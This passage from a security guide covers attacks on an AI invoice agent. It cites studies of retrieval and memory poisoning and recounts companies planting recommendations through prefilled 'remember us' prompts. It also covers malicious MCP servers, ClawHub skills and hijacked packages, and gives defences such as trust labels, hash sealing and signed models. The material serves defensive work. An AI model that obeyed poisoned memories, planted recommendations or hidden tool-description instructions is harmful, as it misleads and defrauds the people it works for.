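2. **Embed.** A second model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
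3. **Search.** The same model turns the question into a vector, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it.
4. **Insert.** The harness puts the closest passages, often five or ten, into the context.

A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is cosine similarity:

```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)
```

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The formula measures only whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, so a false statement about a supplier's payment terms can score as high as the true one.

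The model receives only the top search results, so an attacker only needs to get text into a few of them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five texts for each targeted question to a collection of 2,681,468, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. The five texts made up about 0.0002% of the collection, but the system retrieved only five passages per question, so these texts could make up everything it retrieved.

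*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that this attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the results. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested the harder case of one planted document per question, using GPT-5 mini in four system designs on 921 questions. In the simplest design, the model read ten passages at once and gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. In another, the model worked through all the material on the topic piece by piece, and the figure fell to 24.4%. Both designs answered about 92% of questions correctly without planted documents.

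In three of the four designs, most of the planted document's advantage over an ordinary false passage came from its persuasive wording, and less came from its position in the search results. Improving the search engine would therefore help less than improving how the system handles documents that contradict each other.

### Retrieval defences and their costs

One of Korn's designs, meant to handle such contradictions, gave each passage to a separate model call and had the calls debate the answer. It failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without an attack, which may be partly because Korn's version differed from the original design.

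Filters that look for odd passages can miss planted ones. *ShieldRAG* (2026) found that planted documents are often close in meaning to clean ones, so a filter based on similarity misses them. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that looks for unusual search scores. It caught 59 of 60 wrong answers when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, but none when all five were, probably because there were no normal passages left to compare them with.

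Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, but the warning made matters worse. With one planted passage, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on one set of 100 questions and from 42% to 55% on another. The main model, Llama 3 8B, is small and old, and a current model may respond better, but a company shouldn't rely on such a warning without testing it.

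A defence called TrustRAG, which filters passages and then tries to resolve conflicts between them, cut the rate from 35% to 11%. Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's claim in 60 answers both with and without TrustRAG, but many of the answers produced with the defence mentioned the claim only to question or reject it, so counting mentions alone would have missed the improvement. In six cases, however, the model endorsed a false claim with TrustRAG that it had not endorsed without it.

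*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. Limiting who can add documents avoids much of this problem, because a passage that never enters the collection can't be retrieved.

### What an agent writes into its memory

Memory differs from a document collection in that the agent writes the entries itself. Assistants save users' preferences, details of past projects and explicit instructions, according to Microsoft (2026). An invoice agent might write a short note at the end of a run. When a later invoice arrives, the harness searches the notes much as it searches documents, and adds the matching notes to the context.

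Suppose an email falsely states that a supplier now bills every order in two equal parts, and the agent saves this as a note. Months later, the supplier's invoice arrives twice. The agent finds the note, mistakes the duplicate for the second part and pays it. The email is no longer in the context, so nothing in that run looks suspicious. The agent will retrieve the same note with every later invoice from that supplier. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) says such agents "can be lied to durably". Starting each invoice with an empty context prevents other kinds of error, but it doesn't prevent this one if the harness then loads the false note.

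In April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting from one session to the next. *MemPoison* (2026) appeared in July and tested ten agents. They answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly with clean memory, but poisoned entries shifted 55% to 67% of their answers towards the attacker's target. Cleaning the entries reduced that share to 27%, and a filter for unusual entries reduced it to 43%. Accuracy with clean memory stayed at 93% or above with both defences.

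*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against prompt injection are only partly effective. The note about billing in two parts contains no instruction for such a defence to detect.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Some companies already try to poison AI assistants' memory for profit. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts to plant a recommendation, made by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

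All of these were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and free tools made the buttons easy to add. A clerk at the invoice company who clicks such a button could give an assistant a lasting preference for one supplier, and its later comparisons of suppliers would still look impartial.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many memories changed or whether anyone bought something as a result. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. It advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Security teams can search email for links that open an assistant with a request to remember something.

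### Trust labels that survive a summary

A trust label records how far the system should rely on an entry. One way to set it is to judge the text, but a false note can sound confident. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can exploit such scores, and proposes taking the lower of two values:

```
trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)
```

If a note from an unknown sender scores 0.2 for its source and 0.9 for its content, its trust score is 0.2, and a higher content score would not raise it.

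How the system uses the label matters as well. *Utility Under Attack* ranked memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and their trust. This did no better than having no defence in one test, though it worked in another. It probably failed in the first test because a false memory's close match to the question can make up for its low trust. A close match can't override a firm rule, such as one that low-trust memories can never justify a payment.

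Labels can also get lost. When an agent summarises a web page and saves the summary, the note seems to come from the agent itself. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, and ties what an entry may influence to where its content first came from. The harness has to attach the label, since the model could get it wrong or follow a false claim about the source. For the invoice agent, a stored note might look like this:

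```
{
  "note": "Supplier S-0412 bills large orders in two parts",
  "derived_from": ["email 88213"],
  "source_trust": "outside the company",
  "may_be_used_for": "explaining a mismatch to staff",
  "expires": "2027-03-01"
}
```

Nearly everything the invoice agent learns comes from suppliers, so under strict labeling nearly all its notes would carry the lowest label, including the true and useful ones. The company therefore needs a way for staff to confirm a note and raise its label. The expiry date limits how long an undetected false note can do harm, but it also means the agent must relearn some facts, and it doesn't stop a false note from affecting a payment made the next day.

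### Protecting the supplier record

The supplier record needs the strictest treatment because the payment tool takes the bank account from it. The tool should look up the record by exact supplier number, because a similarity search could return a planted document instead.

The agent should be able to read a supplier's record but not change it. The company can accept requests to change an account only from a short list of sources, such as its supplier portal, and not from invoices or emails. A member of staff then phones the supplier on the number already in the record, because the number in the request could be a thief's, and a colleague approves the change. This delays genuine changes and takes staff time, but suppliers rarely change banks.

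Filtering plays a smaller role here. Code can reject an account number with wrong check digits and flag one that already belongs to another supplier, but it can't tell when a valid account belongs to a thief.

To allow rollback, the database should keep every earlier account number with the date of the change and the names of those who approved it. If a change turns out to be false, staff can restore the old number, cancel scheduled payments and list those that have already gone out. They should also use the "derived_from" field to find and delete any memory notes that came from the same message, and delete any notes the agent later built on those. If they restored only the record, the agent would still have a false explanation for the next odd invoice.

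The company should run its fixed set of test invoices on a copy of the data before and after any large change. It should also compare the two versions of the record. If an import meant to add 30 suppliers also altered one existing account number, every test invoice might still pass, but the comparison would show the altered number.

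## Tools, skills and software packages from third parties

Like the supplier record, the software an agent runs can change between two payments, and most of it comes from people the company has never dealt with. Suppose the invoice company wants its agent to email suppliers about mismatched invoices. An employee installs an MCP server for sending email from a public registry and approves it, and the agent starts using it.

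### From selection to update

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | An employee, or the agent itself, picks the server by name | The name belongs to an imitator |
| Installation | An installer downloads the server and every package it needs | One of those packages is malicious, and its code may run at once |
| Approval | Somebody reads the description and grants access | The code does more than the description admits |
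| Use | The model reads the tool descriptions and requests calls | The code copies data, or the text misleads the model |
| Update | The publisher releases a new version | The new version inherits the old one's permissions |

Approval often gives less protection than it seems to, because the approver usually sees only a name and a short description, while the risk lies in code and dependencies that nobody has inspected. Skills are an extreme case. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically gives its scripts all the access the user has on that computer, with minimal scrutiny.

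### Harm from code and harm from text

A component's code acts outside the model's context. An email server could send a copy of every message to a stranger and still return "sent", and the model couldn't detect it. Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't prevent this, but running the code in a sandbox can limit the damage.

A component's text can influence the model that reads it. According to *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), hidden instructions in a tool's description can work even if the model never runs the tool. Other descriptions imitate the name of a legitimate tool, or use wording tuned to make the model choose their tools more often.

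A tool's description can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. If a description presented a tool as the authoritative source of suppliers' bank details, the invoice agent might use that tool to check a forged account and tell a clerk that the account is genuine. The payment tool would still pay only the account in the supplier record, but the clerk might then ask someone to change the record to the forged account.

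The company can reduce this risk by writing its own short descriptions for third-party tools. If it keeps the publisher's descriptions, whoever approves the tool should see the full text the model will receive, because some programs display only a summary. Many real attacks combine the two kinds of harm. A skill's text includes instructions for the user or the agent to install a "required" program that steals passwords.

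### An email server that copied every message

The package postmark-mcp was an MCP server for sending email through Postmark, a commercial delivery service. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project on GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

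The security company Koi found the malicious package when its monitoring software flagged a change in behaviour. Koi says a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but the developer built this package's good reputation much faster. The developer first uploaded it on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), so all fifteen clean versions were released within about two days.

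The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi put the rate at 1,500 a week and estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were leaking each day. Koi calls this estimate a guess, which assumes that a fifth of the downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, which stopped new installations but left existing ones running. Postmark said it had never published its server on npm, and told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords they had sent by email. The invoice company's copied emails would have included prices, account numbers and disputes with suppliers. The company would have avoided the imitation by following a link from Postmark's own website instead of searching npm for the name.

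### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the skill registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early February, Koi (2026) reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. Most offered something useful, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising videos, and asked the user to install a helper program first. A later benchmark, *MalSkillBench* (2026), found the same trick in most of its real samples. Of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub, 86.3% required a fake prerequisite.

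Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Koi first reported that 11.9% of the skills in the registry were malicious. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700, which was more than twice as many as before but less than 8% of the total. *ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese security company Antiy, counted at least 1,184 malicious skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub, which listed 3,498 skills at the time. Many of the 1,184 were no longer listed, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives 34%, does not give the share of listed skills that were malicious.

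Other figures have changed meaning as people repeated them. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the network company Cisco as saying that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. The registry would then have held about 4,000 skills, far fewer than the 10,700 in which Koi found 824 malicious ones. The percentage may come from dividing a newer count of malicious skills by an older count of all skills in the registry.

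In a technical report for the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, equal to about 1.9% of the skills. They found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills, but a critical problem can be a careless mistake. The headline of Snyk's announcement (2026) gives the number of malicious payloads as 1,467, and Shen and colleagues repeat that claim. However, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security flaw of any kind, or 36.82% of those examined. The 76 confirmed payloads are therefore the better measure of how many skills were deliberately harmful.

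ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every upload. It now approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and rescans all active skills daily. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's maintainers warned that a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through the scans.

### Two popular Python packages

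The attacks on LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework used the genuine packages, not imitations. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two releases of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The attacker had gained access to the project's account on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process.

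An engineer at FutureSearch discovered the attack when a bug in the malicious code used up his computer's memory. An MCP server in his code editor depended on LiteLLM, so the installer had fetched the newest version without him choosing to install it. PyPI quarantined the two releases within hours, after at least tens of thousands of downloads, and the maintainers replaced their credentials and paused new releases. Anyone who had installed either release had to treat every password and key on the affected computer as stolen.

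Microsoft's agent-framework is a package for building agents. On 17 November 2026, a malicious version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC, and version 1.26.2 followed at 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30, according to Read's (2026) analysis for the security company Wiz, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*. The code could steal credentials even if no program ever used the package. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that it targeted access to Microsoft's Azure cloud and to two services that developers use to build and release software.

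The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in a typical 55 minutes. Wiz found that the attacker's collection point had captured at most 50 transmissions, though each could contain several working credentials.

Wiz had not confirmed the cause when it published its analysis that day. The project's public code contained neither the malicious lines nor a release numbered 1.26.1, and the upload lacked files that normally accompany a release, so someone had probably built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly. Someone had stolen the publishing key of another Microsoft Python package earlier in the year, but Wiz had found no link between the two incidents. The last safe version was 1.26.0.

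### What large scans of skills have found

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public code, neither of which was ClawHub, to measure how many were malicious. They flagged 4,287 using pattern matching and a language model that read the instructions. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One publisher was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157.

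The method had a precision of 99.6% on a test set of 300 skills, so almost everything it flagged was malicious. However, half of that set was malicious, so precision would be lower in a real registry, and the manual review is better evidence that the 157 skills are malicious. That total is certainly too low, because when the researchers rechecked a sample of 413 flagged skills that they had not confirmed, 1.9% turned out to be attacks. The same rate among all 4,130 such skills would add about 80. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not activated during the 60-second test.

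Of the 632 problems in the confirmed skills, 84.2% were in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in scripts. An instruction file can also cause harm through code, by telling the agent to download and run a program. Seventy per cent of the malicious skills ran remote code without trying to override the agent's instructions, about 10% tried to override the instructions without running remote code, and 5% did both. A scanner that checks only scripts would therefore miss most of the problems, and one that checks only for manipulative language would miss many of the thefts.

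Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces, including ClawHub. A small model picks out the passages that draw most of its attention when it reads for instructions, and a larger model judges only those passages. This reduces the computation enough to make checking a whole marketplace practical. Human reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 posed as harmless, and the existing scanners used for comparison missed most of those 82. The threshold for flagging was deliberately strict, so 131 is a minimum count of the malicious skills in the scan.

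The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026 (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). The higher figure would be about 0.3% of the skills examined, but ESET gives no error rate, and part of the rise may reflect growth in the number of skills.

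All three shares are far below the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub in February, probably because a single campaign had flooded what was then a small, new registry. A skill chosen at random from a large index would rarely be malicious, but people search for skills, and attackers pick names and subjects to match those searches.

### Flaws in honest MCP servers

Studies of MCP servers have mostly looked for accidental flaws, such as a tool that lets a caller read any file on the computer. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) analysed public code for 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. A language model suggested flaws, and ordinary code checked them against the program. The system produced 27,123 reports. Analysts tested 150 of them, from 100 servers, in a sandbox and reproduced 124, a precision of 82.67%.

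Nearly a third of the reports concerned chains of tools that each look safe on their own. For example, one tool may refuse dangerous commands but not check the contents of a file that another tool has written. Analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chains they tested. Reviewing tools one at a time would miss these flaws, so the invoice company should review the whole set that its agent can use.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, found far fewer problems in more servers. Their program looked for unsafe paths from a caller's input to a sensitive operation, or from outside content back to the model. It detected 30 of 32 known flaws in a benchmark. It reported 549 groups of possible flaws in 15,452 repositories, and manual review confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers, about 0.6% of those scanned. The two studies' totals differ mostly because of how they counted. Hou and colleagues merged overlapping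 results and reviewed them, whereas the other study's 27,123 are mostly unreviewed reports, and one server can produce many.

Neither study shows how many flawed servers are in use, because both analysed copies of public code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) argues that such collections give biased estimates of real exposure. Its researchers searched eleven kinds of source in July 2026 and confirmed 640 live servers that they could test over the internet. This sample is much smaller but closer to what attackers can reach.

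### The version approved and the version run

A company approves a component once and then runs it for months. During that time, the publisher can release new code, a hosted server can change without any release, and someone with access to the computer can edit a skill's files. If the harness records approvals by name, it will give the same access to whatever has that name now.

Attackers have used this gap on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. They cloned skills under similar names, kept the clones harmless while downloads accumulated, and later added instructions to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of these skills had reached 1.7 million installs, counting repeated installs by the same user. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that the security company Zenity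 had identified, but people who had already installed them had to delete their copies by hand.

In November 2026, Kan, Luo and colleagues tested seven agent frameworks and found that in all of them, permissions could remain in effect after a tool's code changed (*Beyond Prompt Injection*, 2026).

Sealing closes the gap by attaching the approval to exact contents instead of a name. For the email server, the record and the check might look like this:

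```
approved:
    component    = "supplier-mail 2.3.1"
    code_hash    = hash of the server and all its packages
    text_hash    = hash of tool names, descriptions and schemas
    permissions  = send mail to addresses in the supplier record

each time the harness loads the server:
    if either hash differs from the approved one:
        refuse to load it and ask for a new review
    otherwise:
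        load it with only the listed permissions
```

Any change, however small, produces a different hash and so requires re-approval. The hash doesn't show whether the change is a repair or an attack, so a person or a reliable scanner has to judge that.

Shen and colleagues built a system of this kind for skills. A committee of auditors reviews each skill, a registry that nobody can secretly alter stores the result, and a loader compares the skill with that record before the model reads any of it. In tests with 1,079 real skills, the loader caught every change made to a skill on the user's computer. For changes that a publisher made after approval, the system was 95.1% accurate. Fetching a record took 52 to 158 milliseconds. The design assumes that honest auditors hold most of the auditing power and that skills can't reach the model except through the loader. Most companies could get much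 of the benefit from an internal list of approved hashes.

Sealing covers only what the company can hash. If somebody else hosts the email server, the company can check the tool descriptions it receives but not the code behind them. A skill that fetches instructions from a website every time it runs has the same weakness, because the instructions can change while the skill's files and their hashes stay the same. Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill for financial advice that downloaded its list of products before answering any question, so its publisher could decide at any time which products the agent recommended and earn a commission on them. A reviewer should reject such a skill or block its network access.

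### Package names that models invent

Sometimes the choice of component is itself an error. Models that write code occasionally call for a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, installing the package brings in the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker could collect them by asking a model questions that programmers commonly ask.

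Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rates are probably much lower for current ones. Newer coding agents can look a package up before they install it. The security company Trend Micro reported in 2025 that agents with such checks invented fewer package names, but still invented some. A lookup catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup finds a real package, which may have a convincing description.

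The invoice agent doesn't need to install packages, so its harness should block it from doing so. Coding agents do need to, but a company can restrict them to an internal registry that holds only packages its staff have approved. If an agent then tries to install a package whose name it made up, the installation fails, even if someone has registered that name on a public registry.

### Registries and scanners as filters

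An internal registry is the strictest form of curation. A public registry that reviews uploads offers less protection, and one that merely indexes public code offers almost none. Curation takes staff time and gives users less choice, which may tempt them to install from other sources. It also depends on reviewers continuing to check items after approving them. A short approved list is realistic for the invoice agent, which needs perhaps five tools and one or two skills.

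Scanners can cover far more components, but they often disagree. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Rivera, Appel and Paz compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. All three agreed on only 0.69% of the skills in the collection. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things, and the comparison doesn't establish which was right. But the number of skills flagged depends heavily on the choice of scanner.

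*MalSkillBench* tested scanners on skills already known to be malicious or harmless. One scanner caught 8.7% of the malicious skills. Another caught 84.0% but also flagged 2,542 harmless skills, more than 60% of the harmless ones in the test. Most of the malicious skills were generated rather than real, so the rates may differ in practice. At that rate of false alarms, a company that used the second scanner as an automatic filter would block most harmless skills, and its staff would soon learn to override the warnings.

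Malicious skills have also passed the scanners on ClawHub. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May 2026, after VirusTotal's checks had begun, and found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered password-stealing programs. A third contained a file too large for many scanners to process. The financial adviser skill and a fifth skill, which drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme, contained no conventional malware. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced that NVIDIA's scanner would also check skills.

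The simple fix for the oversized file is to treat anything a scanner can't read as unapproved. The last two are harder. A program can recognise code that steals passwords, but whether a recommendation is honest depends on who profits from it. Scanning is therefore most useful for rejecting known malware before a person reviews a component, and a component shouldn't get extra access for passing a scan.

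### Pinning, waiting and reviewing changes

The company can pin tools and packages as it pins a model file, but it must also pin every package they depend on. The engineer at FutureSearch, for example, received LiteLLM through another program. Package managers can write the full list, with a hash for each file, to a lockfile.

Pinning a version does not determine when to upgrade. Many companies now wait a fixed time after each release before installing it, so that others can find problems first. The four cases give an idea of how long the wait would need to be.

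| Case | Time until removal or public warning | Pinned to an earlier version | One-day wait | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | About nine days | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
| ClawHub skills | Varied, up to months | No clean version existed | Often exposed | Sometimes exposed |
| LiteLLM | Hours | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| agent-framework | About 55 minutes | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The nine days for postmark-mcp run from the bad release to 26 September, when *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, recorded it as malicious. A one-week wait would have ended two days too early. On ClawHub, the skill with the oversized file was still available in mid-May, although another security company had described it in March.

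Waiting works only if somebody checks new releases in the meantime. Security companies do this automatically for popular registries, which is how Koi found postmark-mcp. The LiteLLM attack was discovered because a user installed the package and his computer failed. If everybody waited two weeks, some attacks would take longer to find.

A company can partly protect itself by reviewing the changes between two versions of a component, which is much less work than reviewing the whole component. Anyone who compared version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with the previous version would have seen one new line containing an unfamiliar email address. For agent-framework, comparing the release with the project's public code would have revealed files with no published source. Large updates are harder to review, particularly when a package arrives with dozens of changed dependencies, and an attacker can make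 malicious code look like routine maintenance. For tools and skills, the review should cover descriptions and instructions as well as code.

All three defences delay security fixes. The studies of MCP servers suggest that accidental flaws are common, and a company that stays on an old version keeps the flaws in it. Publishing a fix can also increase the risk for those who haven't installed it, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. A blanket rule to wait 14 days would then leave the company open to a known attack while it guards against the possibility that the update is malicious.

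Which danger is greater depends on who can reach the component. The invoice agent's PDF library opens attachments from anyone who has the company's email address, so a serious flaw in it needs fixing the same day. Fixes to the library that formats the monthly spending report can usually wait, because it reads only internal data. The company could apply its normal waiting period to ordinary releases and make an exception for fixes to flaws that outsiders can exploit.

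The exception needs its own check, because an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent security fix. Before installing a release early, staff should find an advisory about the flaw from a source other than the package itself, read the changes, and run the new version on the test invoices without access to real credentials. If these checks take until the next day, staff can switch off the PDF tool in the meantime and read the attachments themselves on a computer that doesn't use the flawed library.

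## Signatures, build records and component lists

Before the invoice company installs an update, it needs to know that the update comes from the project it names. Hashes, digital signatures, build attestations and transparency logs are cryptographic records that help with this. A valid signature shows only that somebody with a particular key signed particular contents. The component may still be unsafe, because the signer may be dishonest, careless or using a stolen key.

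### What each record proves

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. If a downloaded file has the expected hash, it is identical to the file that somebody hashed earlier. The hash doesn't identify that person, and it offers no protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash.

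To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign a file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact hash, but not who that person was or whether they had examined the file. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version of the package, including the one that copied users' emails, and all the signatures would have been valid.

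A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was made. It lists the source code, the exact revision, the service that built the file and the file's hash. A customer can use it to trace the file back to readable source code. If the build service is trustworthy and secure, the record proves that the file came from that code. The code may still be malicious, and the maintainers may not have approved the release.

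SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for build records. Its first build level requires only that a record exists. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the project's own build steps.

A transparency log is a public list that anyone can check, where old entries can't be changed or removed without detection. The log combines the hashes of its entries in a tree, so proving that one of n entries is present takes only about log₂(n) hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. Logging prevents an attacker from hiding a signed release from everyone except its victims. However, the log also accepts malicious releases, so somebody has to monitor it.

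Sigstore, a free public service, combines signatures with a transparency log. A developer signs in with an existing account, or a build service presents its own identity token. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a temporary key. After signing, the software discards the key, and the log keeps a record of the signature. This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can obtain a valid certificate.

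### Checking a model before the agent loads it

Suppose an accounting vendor fine-tunes an open-weight model for invoices and releases it from a GitHub repository. The vendor uses Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing software hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest:

```
config.json          SHA-256  c07e...
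model.safetensors    SHA-256  9f2c...
tokenizer.json       SHA-256  41ab...

signed by: release workflow of example-vendor/invoice-model
```

The company's software first recalculates the hashes. A model with 14 billion weights at two bytes each is 28 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second takes about half a minute. The software should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, because an added pickle file could run code when the model loads.

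It then verifies the signature and compares the signer's identity with the one the company recorded when it chose the vendor. Without this comparison, the signature gives almost no protection, because an attacker can get a valid Sigstore certificate for their own account.

The build record names the repository, branch and revision that produced the model, and it can also list the hashes of the base model and the training data. If the vendor trained the model on its own machines, no independent service can confirm these details, so the company has to trust the vendor.

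Finally, a policy combines the results:

```
load the model only if:
    all files match the manifest, with none missing or added
    the signature is valid and appears in the public log
    signer      = the vendor's release workflow
    repository  = example-vendor/invoice-model, permanent ID 456789
    branch      = main
    the manifest's hash is on the company's list of tested models

otherwise:
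    keep the current model and alert the staff
```

A model that passes these checks comes from the vendor's release process and is the same one the company tested. A model that the vendor unknowingly trained on poisoned invoices would also pass, so the company still needs its test invoices and the limits on the payment tool. If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the company can create and sign a manifest after its own tests, but the manifest only proves that the files haven't changed since the company signed it.

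NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue with OpenSSF's format in 2025. The npm package registry's Trusted Publishing, generally available since July 2025, automatically creates a build record for each release, except for packages built from private repositories, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). GitHub, which owns npm, says PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates also support trusted publishing. But that doesn't show how many of their packages use it, or how many customers check the build records.

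### Malicious packages with valid build records

Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived keys that maintainers used to store for uploading packages. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the build service sends the registry a signed identity token, and the registry grants permission to publish for a few minutes.

On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services project. All had valid SLSA build records, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026). The project protected its main branch, so the attacker ran the builds from temporary branches. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch.

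The build records named the temporary branches and are still in Sigstore's log. A customer who accepted only packages built from the main branch would have rejected these, but one who checked only for a valid record from the right repository would have installed them. The maintainers could have restricted publishing to a protected branch, or used a newer npm option that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, but neither was required. BoostSecurity inferred the project's settings from what the attacker did, and had not confirmed how the attacker got into the account.

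*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case similar to Red Hat's. In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to a compromised npm package that also had a valid record. The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that trusted publishing checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to publish it. A second person's approval would address this better than another signature, but many small projects have only one maintainer.

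### When a repository's name changes hands

In the Red Hat case, the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account. An attacker could exploit a flaw disclosed in October 2026 without doing so. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name, although GitHub's tokens also contained a permanent numeric ID. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could register the old name and publish new versions of the package.

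Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). The flaw affected only packages whose trusted repository had never published a version to npm, because npm recorded the permanent ID at the first successful release (The Hacker News, 2026, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*). GitHub retires some heavily used names, and Bloom left those out of its count.

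Bloom tested the attack on a package of its own. The release had a valid build record naming the repository that had taken over the old name. Every signature was genuine, but npm had linked publishing permission to a name that could change owners. A customer who expected that name would have had to compare the permanent ID to notice anything wrong. Abandoned account names on Hugging Face create the same weakness for models.

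Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setup now expires unless the repository publishes successfully within 48 hours, and the first release ties the setup to the permanent ID. Zorz notes that GitHub did not make clear in its statement whether it also tied permanent IDs to older setups that had already published. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

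According to BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats*, GitHub has started adding permanent IDs to the main identity field of its tokens for new repositories, and existing repositories can opt in. This prevents the new owner of a name from obtaining the old owner's identity.

Such flaws matter more when agents choose and install software. Using data from dozens of organisations, Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. People are unlikely to check that many packages by hand, so the installer has to enforce the policy.

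### The missing release behind agent-framework

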